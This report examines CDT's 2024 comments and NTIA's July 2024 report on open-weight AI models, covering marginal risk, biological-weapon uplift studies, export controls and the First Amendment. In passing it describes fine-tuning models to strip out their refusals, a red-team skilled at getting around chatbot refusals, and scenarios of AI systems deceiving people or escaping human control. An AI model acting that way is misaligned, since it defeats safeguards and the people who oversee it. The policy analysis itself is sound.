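# The Center for Democracy and Technology's response to the US government's July 2024 report on open-weight AI models

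## The government's question and the coalition letter of March 2024

On 30 July 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties nonprofit, said the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had "correctly concluded" that the evidence of new risks from open-weight AI models was not yet sufficient to justify new restrictions on distributing them. The NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, carried CDT's statement the same day. An open-weight model is a large general-purpose AI model that anyone can download and run, often called an "open foundation model" in documents of the period.

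NTIA has about 500 employees, and much of its work is managing the federal government's radio spectrum and widening internet access. At a think-tank event on 21 March 2024, its head, Alan Davidson, described the AI question as "an important homework assignment" from the President (transcript in CSIS, *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy*, 2024).

### Why nobody can undo a release

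A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns a prompt into text or an image. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse, refuse a request or cut a customer off.

A developer who posts the weights gives all of that up. NTIA's later report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes the consequences. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They might use texts in a language the developer neglected, or examples chosen to strip out the model's refusals, and either costs far less than training a model from scratch. Users can also run the model on their own computers, so a hospital can keep patient records in-house, but the developer cannot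 see what anyone does with the model. The developer also cannot take the weights back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

This makes any rule hard to time. If a government restricts a harmless model, it can lift the restriction later, with some research and business lost in the meantime, but it cannot recall a dangerous model after allowing its release.

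### Section 4.6 and the request for comment

President Biden put the question to the Commerce Department in section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He gave the department 270 days, which ran out on 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send him a report on the benefits and risks of publishing weights, with recommendations. The department was to act through Davidson and to consult the State Department. Section 4.6 gave NTIA no power to restrict anything. (A later order rescinded the whole of 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but by then NTIA had long since reported.)

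The section covers only what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" is a term from export control, for technology with both civilian and military applications. To meet the definition a model must satisfy all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, where the model learns from patterns in the data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that include the weights;
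- it works across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. The definition applies regardless of technical safeguards, so it still covers a model that refuses dangerous requests.

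This definition is narrower than the debate it started. Travis Hall, who oversaw the work at NTIA, told the CSIS audience that it covered only the most advanced models and that "there are not many". NTIA later acknowledged that many open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and fell outside it. The definition is also slightly circular, because a model qualifies only if it is good at dangerous tasks or could easily become so, and NTIA's work was largely to find out whether published models were good at such tasks. In practice, the agency also invited comment on models outside the definition.

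NTIA posted its request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 21 February 2024. It appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February, and the public had thirty days, until 27 March, to answer some forty questions in docket NTIA-2023-0009. Several were factual, such as how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one and whether anyone can regain control of weights already released. Others concerned definitions, such as whether "widely available" should mean 10,000 recipients, a million, or open publication. NTIA asked how the risks compared with those of closed models and of other software and information sources. It also asked whether hosting sites should refuse models that fail some safety standard, and what role the government should have in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights. Another question was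 whether computing power was a sound proxy for danger, since the executive order used a cutoff of 10^26 operations in training.

NTIA counted 332 comments in reply. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* put the number at 362.

### The letter to Secretary Raimondo

On 25 March, two days before the deadline, a coalition wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NTIA. CDT and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had drafted the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Its 47 signatories were 23 organisations and 24 academics. The organisations included digital-rights campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the free-market R Street Institute, and the technology industry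 group Chamber of Progress. In the announcement that Mozilla (2024) published, Kevin Bankston, CDT's senior adviser on AI governance, emphasised that the signatories ranged from "progressive groups to more market-oriented groups".

The list of signatories was useful to an official deciding what was politically safe, but it is weaker evidence about risk than it looks. None of the large AI companies signed the letter, but two of the signatories, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, publish open-weight models themselves, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan signed a letter that relies on their own research.

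The coalition's breadth also kept the letter mild. In its own announcement, Mozilla accused the makers of closed models of hiding "a clear agenda to stifle competition" behind fears of misuse. The joint letter makes no such accusation and keeps to three points on which all the signatories could agree.

One of the letter's points was that open models benefit society and that policy should sustain and expand those benefits. The signatories based this on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, reuse and change. They cited a Harvard Business School estimate that such software is worth more than $8 trillion, and a Synopsys audit that found some of it in 96% of 1,067 commercial codebases. It is unclear how far these figures apply to AI models. Hall had said at the CSIS event that open source is a licensing regime and that a developer can make weights widely available without it. A programmer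 can also read source code line by line, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

A footnote cites better evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that an auditor with access to a model's weights can attack it harder and interpret it more thoroughly than one who can only send it prompts. That bears on the signatories' claims that regulators, researchers and journalists can test an open model for its effects on different demographic groups, and that independent scientists can study its dangers. The signatories added that open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, so small firms, and communities the big companies overlook, can build their own services. In the Open Technology Institute's *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics in Urging the Commerce Department* (2024), one signatory feared that without open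 models, AI would repeat the history of the internet, where a few large companies came to dominate most of what people do online.

### Marginal risk

The signatories also wanted policy to rest on "clear evidence of marginal risks", meaning the risks an open-weight model adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already make possible.

The signatories used disinformation as their example. Someone who wants fake photographs for a political campaign can make them with an open-weight image model. But DALL-E 3, OpenAI's closed image generator, might also produce them, and so would Photoshop, with more labour. The marginal risk of the open model is only the harm that would not have happened without it. The signatories expected little such harm in this case, and cited Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the cost of making false content is not the bottleneck for a successful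 disinformation operation.

Mass disinformation is a convenient example for the signatories. NTIA's request for comment also named fake intimate images of real people who never consented to them, which the signatories did not address. Open models compare less favorably with closed ones on this harm, because the operator of a closed image generator can refuse a prompt, while no operator can refuse one given to a model on the user's own computer.

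NTIA already favored the measure the coalition was urging. Four days before the letter, Davidson had told the CSIS audience that NTIA had "already learned" to compare the risks of open weights with those of closed models and of information already on the internet. The letter therefore deserves little of the credit for the agency's decision to adopt marginal risk as its standard in July. NTIA also made the standard stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies such as search engines or smaller AI models, and greater for future releases than for the models already in circulation. The last condition follows because releases are irreversible, and a restriction does little about weights that thousands of people already hold. NTIA's staff also cautioned, as the letter had not, that the existence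 of one unsafe system does not make it wise to publish another.

The word "clear" was more contentious than "marginal" because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Civil liberties groups ordinarily take this position, and it is reasonable for most products. It is harder to defend for a release that nobody can reverse, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might emerge only after the model is out, as NTIA also pointed out in July.

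The signatories granted that openness may make some risks worse. As their last point, they argued that the government should then choose a remedy that fits the particular harm, such as enforcing civil rights law or the law on unfair trade. A footnote gives the example of biological weapons, where the executive order aimed to strengthen the screening of customers who buy biological sequences. This screening works whichever model the customer used, and even if they used none. An equivalent checkpoint is harder to identify for a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory supplies.

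### The worry about export controls

Much of the letter's sharper language concerns the Bureau of Industry and Security, which, like NTIA, is part of the Commerce Department. The bureau administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies Americans may send abroad. In December 2023 its head, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, spoke at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (recorded as *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez*). In the passage the signatories quote, he said of large language models that "we're having those discussions" and that a team was working on an answer. Two months earlier the journalist Karen Hao had reported in The Atlantic that the department was considering a blockade on general-purpose AI programs. Neither Estevez's remarks nor Hao's report amounted to a proposal, but the signatories had reason to take the possibility of restrictions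 seriously.

The case for such controls built on the United States' existing restrictions on selling China the advanced chips it needs to train large models. Gregory Allen, who moderated the CSIS event, observed that releasing the weights might give China the capabilities that the chip restrictions were meant to withhold. But anyone can download a file from a public website, so an export control on weights would in effect forbid Americans to publish them without a government licence.

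The letter's signatories argued that broad controls could hold back American companies, as controls on encryption in early web browsers had held back international online commerce. They also argued that controls could hamper safety testing, which often depends on open models, and that a licensing system would burden small firms most. They added that the controls might not work. Carrick Flynn had concluded in a 2020 paper for the same Georgetown centre that new export rules on general-purpose AI software were unlikely to succeed.

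Such restrictions might also be unconstitutional. American courts presume against prior restraint, a government rule that blocks publication in advance. The signatories cited two appeals court rulings that treated encryption source code as protected speech. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the firmer support, because the court in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote. Both cases concerned code that programmers write and read, and the signatories said only that courts "may" extend the reasoning to weights.

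The bureau did eventually impose controls on closed models. On 12 June 2026, it directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The government later removed the controls, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter contains five main requests to Raimondo and the rest of the administration:

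- evaluate the specific risks of openness rigorously, and develop better proxies for risk than training compute alone;
- support more research and development on open approaches to AI;
- work with the open-source community on better standards for testing and releasing open models;
- let the public comment on any export controls the bureau might propose for AI models;
- put both NTIA's report and any decision on export controls through a review in which the agencies for science, civil rights and competition policy take part alongside the security agencies.

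The last request addressed a gap in section 4.6, where Biden had named only the State Department as an agency that Commerce must consult and had left the choice of others to Raimondo. The signatories copied their letter to 23 officials, including the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the National Science Foundation, along with Estevez and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan.

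The signatories did not state how much marginal risk would justify a restriction, or who should measure it. It would have been very hard for 47 signatories to agree on a figure. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) also filed its own comment on 27 March, the day the docket closed.

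## CDT's comment of 27 March 2024

CDT (2024) wrote this comment alone, so it could argue in more detail than a letter with 47 signatories allowed. The comment's three parts cover the benefits of open-weight models, their marginal risks, and the policies the government might adopt. CDT mainly argued that nobody had yet made an adequate case that existing or imminent open models added a substantial risk, and that broad limits on publishing them would therefore be premature.

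### Market power and innovation

CDT took its headings for the benefits of open-weight models (distributing power, catalyzing innovation and ensuring transparency) from a December 2023 brief by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

Training a large model is expensive, so the market for closed models tends toward a few suppliers. Besides the effect on prices, CDT worried that if most employers screen applicants with the same model, a person wrongly rated poorly may be rejected everywhere. A handful of companies would also decide what may be expressed through a new layer of information technology. A business that builds on an open-weight model can choose its host and switch when it likes. Developers CDT had interviewed complained that closed providers kept changing their models and terms, which made it hard to keep a product stable.

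CDT acknowledged that open source can also entrench large companies, as Google's free Android and Chrome software did for Google. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that a company that releases a model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products, and that few organisations besides the big laboratories can afford to train a leading model. Open weights therefore help firms that build on models more than firms that hope to compete with the companies training them.

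On innovation, CDT cited cheap adaptations of Meta's Llama. Researchers had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for under $600 and another called Koala for about $100, and in preliminary assessments both performed about as well as the models behind ChatGPT. These figures exclude what Meta had already spent. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model alone cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. They also noted that people who want to make a model more dangerous can fine-tune it cheaply.

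### What an auditor can do with the weights

CDT's best argument for openness concerns outside audits. Someone auditing a closed service can type a prompt and read the answer. To find a harmful answer, the auditor has to think of a prompt that produces it, and a slight change of wording may change the result. An auditor with the weights, CDT explained, can do several other things:

- calculate how changes to the input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures systematically;
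- find out which words in a prompt did most to produce a particular decision;
- examine the model's internal layers for capabilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal;
- read the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, including those it does not print.

The last of these mattered in a study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, published that month, which CDT used as its main example. The study compared how language models judge speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model, was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in African American English. Another test compared the probabilities of a whole set of adjectives, but the researchers could not run it on GPT-4 because OpenAI's programming interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely next words or word fragments. They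 also had to leave GPT-4 out of the tests that used perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to a text.

The example supports CDT less than it seems to. Hofmann and colleagues got their most alarming result through the closed service, and OpenAI could have removed the obstacle by returning more probabilities without releasing the weights. Seger and colleagues recommended similar arrangements, such as a special interface for researchers or controlled downloads for vetted auditors.

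CDT answered that the company would still choose its own examiners. More than 300 researchers had signed an open letter complaining that AI companies suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of evaluation. Seger and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested that an independent body could decide who gets access. Without such a body, an auditor whose findings embarrass the developer is much safer using a downloaded copy of the model.

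CDT also cited the discovery of child sexual abuse images in LAION, a public dataset of training images. Investigators could find the images only because the dataset was open. But a developer can publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret, so the example is an argument for open data.

### Biological weapons: the evidence in early 2024

CDT wrote that no one had yet clearly demonstrated a marginal risk of people using foundation models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its evidence on biological weapons came mainly from two experiments from January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI.

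RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Eight specialists in biology or security then scored the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale.

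The plans averaged 3.52 without a chatbot and 3.30 with one. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The specialists rated no team's plan satisfactory.

With so few teams, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Scores for the four internet-only teams alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot. They had added a team skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, and it scored highest, at 5.24. They attributed its score on biology mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature. They also graded its plan more leniently, without the group discussion that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

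OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 100 people working alone (CDT mistakenly called them teams). Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five written questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

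| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. According to a footnote, the gain in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

The experts' result is more relevant to open weights because OpenAI gave them a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. That version resembled an open-weight model after a user has trained the refusals out of it. In the RAND experiment, one of the chatbots refused to answer so often that its teams went back to searching the web. The experts also knew more biology than the students, so the missing refusals may not explain their larger gains.

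CDT reported both studies' main findings fairly but relied too heavily on the lack of statistical significance. It concluded that the models' useful information was essentially what one could find on the internet. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that the chatbots of 2023 gave no very large advantage in planning or research. OpenAI warned that its sample could reveal only very large effects, and that in tests for danger, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm. Nine days before CDT filed, Walsh (2024) had cautioned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither result was conclusive and that the same differences might have been significant with many more participants. The results also revealed little about later models, and Mouton and colleagues stated that they had not measured how far the models they tested fell short of being useful to an attacker.

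CDT also argued, independently of these experiments, that even if a model did teach an attacker something, the main barriers to an attack would be materials, equipment and logistics. OpenAI's researchers also thought that laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck, since dangerous information was already easier to find online than they had expected. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. CDT therefore preferred measures such as compulsory screening of DNA orders and better detection of outbreaks. It found no comparable public research on chemical or nuclear weapons, but guessed that tests would give similar results.

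### Cyberattacks, loss of control, China and civil rights

On cyberattacks, CDT relied on a February 2024 report in which Microsoft and OpenAI described how hackers were using their models. The companies saw attackers becoming somewhat more productive but no particularly novel techniques. CDT added that defenders would have the same tools for finding and fixing flaws, though it did not claim defenders would necessarily benefit more. This evidence is awkward for CDT because Microsoft and OpenAI could observe the hackers by running the service, and nobody can compile such a report on a model that people run on their own computers.

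Researchers had also shown that people could weaken the safeguards of both open and closed models, so CDT doubted that removable safeguards distinguished open models from closed ones.

CDT was most sceptical of the risk that AI systems might deceive people, copy themselves to other machines or otherwise escape human control. It did not dismiss the possibility, because the harm could be enormous. But it objected that philosophers had developed the main arguments before today's language models existed, and that people's estimates of the probability are closer to personal beliefs than to measurements. It also cited research suggesting that apparent sudden jumps in models' abilities depend on how researchers measure them. These are reasons to distrust any confident forecast, including a forecast that nothing will go wrong, which CDT did not make.

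On competition with China, CDT argued that American restrictions would achieve little because so many good models came from elsewhere. Among models with more than 35 billion parameters on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it found several from China, others from France and the United Arab Emirates, and only one American family, Llama 2. CDT thought controls on American models would slow open development somewhat and give foreign developers a larger share of the market. It acknowledged that it had no access to classified information.

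CDT treated harms to civil rights as proven but not unique to open models, since researchers had already found racial and gender bias in closed models. A model that looks fair on its own may also produce unfair results once a company builds it into a hiring or lending system. CDT therefore wanted regulators to enforce existing law, such as the Fair Housing Act, against whoever uses a model to make such decisions.

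The comment is least thorough on the harms with the best evidence. CDT described sexual images of children, fake intimate images of real people, and fraud as serious and already happening, but set them aside as outside the focus of NTIA's inquiry. It conceded that open models might ultimately generate more objectionable material than closed ones, but argued that small image models, which nobody could suppress, might be just as harmful, and that social networks were a better place to intervene. Social networks can limit how far an image spreads, but someone may already have used it for blackmail in private.

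### Precaution and irreversible release

CDT conceded the main practical difference between open and closed models, which is that the publisher of an open-weight model cannot tighten its filters or ban users as the company running a closed model can. After fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in January 2024, Microsoft tightened the filters on the image generator that had produced them. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, banned the user behind automated calls that imitated President Biden. CDT also accepted that a publisher cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release or make users install a safer version, and that malicious users have a reason to keep the unsafe one.

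Seger and colleagues argued for precaution from the same facts. Developers have often discovered what a model can do only after releasing it. The usual defence of open-source software, that defenders find flaws and quickly distribute repairs, works poorly for AI because researchers often cannot locate the cause of a model's behaviour or fix it completely. Users also have less reason to install a repair, because a safety update to a model often removes something they could do before, whereas a software update usually protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues concluded that developers should assume the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm, and should keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first.

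Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, and CDT accepted that future models might. They disagreed about what the government should do in the meantime. CDT cited the paper by Seger and colleagues among works that theorise about catastrophe without specific factual evidence, and argued that American government has traditionally had to show a particular danger before restricting speech or science. It added that companies with closed models enforce their own rules imperfectly, and that anything on the open web already cannot be withdrawn.

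CDT proposed an early-warning system. It asked for steady funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to create reliable tests, because CDT doubted that existing tests measured risk well. It also wanted the government to track new models' capabilities and consider what information it needed from developers, so that officials could tell when a model had crossed a threshold of material marginal risk.

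The system CDT proposed can contain a dangerous model only if the government learns of the danger before the developer posts the weights. A later warning may still help the government prepare. Yet CDT advised that courts might treat a duty to report before publication as an informal prior restraint. It said that a need to detect serious risks might justify such a duty, but that it could not predict how a court would rule.

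### Which rules the Constitution might allow

CDT ranked the government's options by how likely they were to violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. From most to least doubtful, they were:

- **Licensing.** A rule that developers need permission before publishing weights would probably count as a prior restraint. It would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a judge.
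- **Compulsory disclosure.** The government can more easily require commercial developers to report plain facts about a model than make every developer explain its choices about what the model may express.
- **Compulsory risk assessment.** CDT recommended confining this to how a model functions, because courts might see a duty to assess its opinions or language as interference with editorial judgment.
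- **Rules for particular uses.** The government has broad power to forbid discrimination in housing, employment and credit, to set terms for the AI it buys, and to prosecute deceptive marketing.

A rule's position on this list does not determine how it would affect open developers. CDT considered laws that apply only after publication constitutionally safer than licensing. But Stanford HAI warned that one such law, making developers liable for whatever people generate with modified versions of their models, would most burden open developers, who cannot control the modifications.

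CDT also objected to rules based on training compute, because the amount of compute used to train a model does not clearly correspond to any specific danger. A specialised model for designing DNA sequences might have only 7 billion parameters and still be more hazardous than a much larger chatbot, so a court might find such a rule a poor fit for the problem. Falling costs strengthen the objection. Seger and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically possible for $450,000. A fixed limit therefore lets through more capable models every year. Compute is still a reasonable basis for deciding which models to examine, though not which to forbid, because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

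### How strong the First Amendment argument was

CDT based its constitutional argument mainly on the two encryption rulings cited in the coalition letter. The judges in *Bernstein* compared encryption code to a mathematician's equations and rejected a scheme that required a license to publish it. Their opinion was later withdrawn, so it is not binding, but courts may still find its reasoning persuasive.

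CDT overstated *Junger*, which remains good law. CDT said the court found that the government had failed to justify its export controls. The court actually held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back to the trial court because the government had since amended the controls. It did not decide whether national security might outweigh the right to publish.

Both courts also considered it important that programmers can read source code, and CDT acknowledged that weights differ in this respect. But it said that weights are arguably more expressive than encryption software, since people use them to produce essays, pictures and answers, and that the Constitution also protects a reader's right to receive information. A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), partly supports CDT's argument. The court treated even object code, the ones and zeros that a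 machine runs, as potentially expressive. But it also upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government that wanted to restrict the weights of a model that helps design a weapon would surely argue that the restriction was likewise aimed at what the model does.

If judges followed that approach, they would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the test for prior restraints. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it directly and materially. CDT's legal argument would then depend on its reading of the evidence. The evidence favored CDT in March 2024, but good evidence of a serious marginal risk would weaken both its legal argument and its argument about the evidence.

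CDT warned that the Supreme Court might soon change the doctrine, citing two pending cases on state social media laws. The Court decided them together as *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. That supports CDT's view that a developer exercises editorial judgment in deciding what a model will and will not produce. But the justices did not consider whether model weights are speech, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such choices to an AI system. The Court also sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. To have an entire law on open weights struck down, and not just its application to one model, a developer would have to show that the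 law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

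## NTIA's July 2024 report and CDT's reaction

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restricting open-weight models nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA advised the government to let developers publish weights for now, watch for rising risks, and prepare to act on them.

NTIA rejected restricting weights immediately. It argued that this would hamper research on safety and bias and cut off much of the evidence officials needed, and that the risks would remain if other countries able to build such models did not do the same. NTIA also rejected leaving openness alone, or even subsidising it, with no monitoring, because that would make it harder for the government to notice a new danger or respond to it.

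Summaries of the report differed in emphasis. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" wide availability. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* describes the findings as "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions are needed. FedScoop's summary was closer to the full report, in which NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast for it to conclude whether open weights added more risk than benefit overall.

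### What the evidence covered

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but a few paragraphs earlier it had called the same comparison unclear. Its endnote to the stronger claim cites only a possible counterexample, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. NTIA also cited a RAND experiment nearby, but that experiment involved 12 small teams and could not have established such a broad claim.

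NTIA thought open-weight models might add most to near-term cyberattack risk through phishing and similar deception. It discussed the danger of AI systems escaping human control only in an endnote, because such harm would probably require more capable systems than any then known. CDT had been similarly sceptical.

Abusive images were the main exception. NTIA found that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people, compared with both closed models and older tools. Anyone with a set of pictures can fine-tune an open model to make more, in quantities that overwhelm moderators and police. CDT had set these harms aside as outside the inquiry's focus.

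NTIA still did not recommend restrictions, partly because the models used in this way are small. One of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far too few to fall under a rule for dual-use foundation models. The finding of insufficient evidence therefore applies to the largest models and has little bearing on the smaller models that people were already misusing.

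### Active monitoring, step by step

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act when a risk crossed one. It acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

NTIA wanted officials to study closed models as an early warning, because it assumed open models would reach the same capabilities months or years later. It said the government should encourage audits of the most capable closed models and require them where it had the authority. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, already planned to test leading models before and after deployment. NTIA also asked the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

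For each risk, officials would keep at least one indicator, a threshold for it, and a list of possible responses. NTIA gave several examples of indicators:

- whether a model can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images;
- whether an AI agent can manipulate things outside the computer system it runs on;
- how often a model makes things up, and how racially biased its answers are;
- how widely people have adopted a system;
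- how easily someone can obtain physical materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI.

In the second step, officials would estimate what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. Commenters had disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had shrunk from around 28 months for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about eight months for GPT-3.5. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

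Closed models give officials an early warning only if they develop a capability before open models do, which is often not the case for the tools biologists use to design proteins and DNA. CSET told NTIA that most of these tools are open models from academic laboratories. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model for DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. NTIA wrote that capable tools of this kind deserved attention regardless of their size.

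For the second step, NTIA also wanted the government to hire social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as technical specialists, since a model's capabilities alone do not determine what people will do with it.

NTIA set a high bar for the last step. Officials should consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. The measures NTIA kept available were:

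- banning a model's distribution completely, including access through the developer's own service;
- forbidding publication of the weights but allowing people to use the model through a service;
- requiring a licence before release;
- making hosting sites keep restricted weights off their platforms;
- acting somewhere other than the model, for example by restricting dangerous materials, improving email filters against phishing, or supporting victims of abusive images.

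NTIA suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might authorize restrictions, but it did not examine the question in detail. It also wanted the government to promote openness, for instance by offering subsidies and giving researchers shared computing power, while monitoring the risks.

### A worked example

In an appendix, NTIA applied the method to the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon. The example uses two indicators: how much training a person needs before a model can help them make the weapon, and how hard the materials are to get. The table lists the responses officials might consider for each combination. "Models" means restricting particular classes of model, both open and closed. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data.

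| Source of materials | Average adult, hobbyist or bachelor's graduate | Master's graduate | Person with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
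| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Much of this fits CDT's argument that materials and equipment are the main barriers to an attack. If a model helps only people with doctorates, restricting it is never an option. But if a model can guide an average adult and the law already regulates the materials heavily, restricting the model is the only option left, and CDT's preference for controls on materials does not address that case.

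NTIA stressed that it was using the grid to illustrate a process, not to recommend actual thresholds. Like the signatories of the coalition letter, it did not specify how much marginal risk would be too much. It left that decision, the most contentious one, for specialists in each field to make.

### CDT's statement

Kevin Bankston made CDT's statement. MeriTalk quoted three sentences of it, and CDT's website does not appear to have a fuller version. Bankston agreed that there was "not yet enough evidence of novel risks" to justify new restrictions, and pointed to "much clearer evidence" of the benefits, which he listed as transparency, security, innovation, competition, and access to AI for historically marginalised communities.

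The three sentences do not mention monitoring. That is no sign that CDT opposed it, since CDT had asked for something similar in March.

Bankston was right about NTIA's advice on restrictions. He did not mention that NTIA had also declined to rule out future restrictions, though his "not yet" allows for them. The comparison with benefits was his own, and NTIA was less sure of the benefits than he was. On competition, for example, NTIA expected open weights to help firms that build products on top of models, but not to change the market for the most advanced models very much. It warned that having many open models might even make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

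Bankston's inclusion of security in his list is also questionable. In its March comment, CDT had cautioned that some of the usual assumptions about open source and security might not hold for AI, and that the subject needed more study. Like Bankston, NTIA head Davidson drew a hopeful parallel between open-source software and AI. In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), he recalled that people had come to see open-source software as safer because many outsiders could find its bugs.

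### Where NTIA agreed with CDT

The table compares CDT's positions in its comment with NTIA's in July. The request for a review across agencies comes from the coalition letter.

| Issue | CDT, March 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk as the test | Yes | Yes, with stricter conditions | Agreed |
| Restrictions now | Premature | Not on current evidence | Agreed |
| Capacity to monitor | Fund better tests at NIST and track new capabilities | Add audits, research, thresholds and specialist staff | Agreed, and NTIA went further |
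| Later restrictions | Conceivable, but licensing would probably be a prior restraint | Keep bans and licensing available | Partly differed |
| Compute thresholds | A poor basis for rules | A rough first filter | Largely agreed |
| First Amendment | A major obstacle to restrictions | An issue for later legal analysis | NTIA took no position |
| Civil rights enforcement | Enforce existing law against those who use models to make decisions | Existing law applies, but its reach across the industry needs study | Partly agreed |
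| Review across agencies | Include science, civil rights and competition agencies in reviewing the report and any export controls | Agencies should work together on monitoring | Silent on the review |

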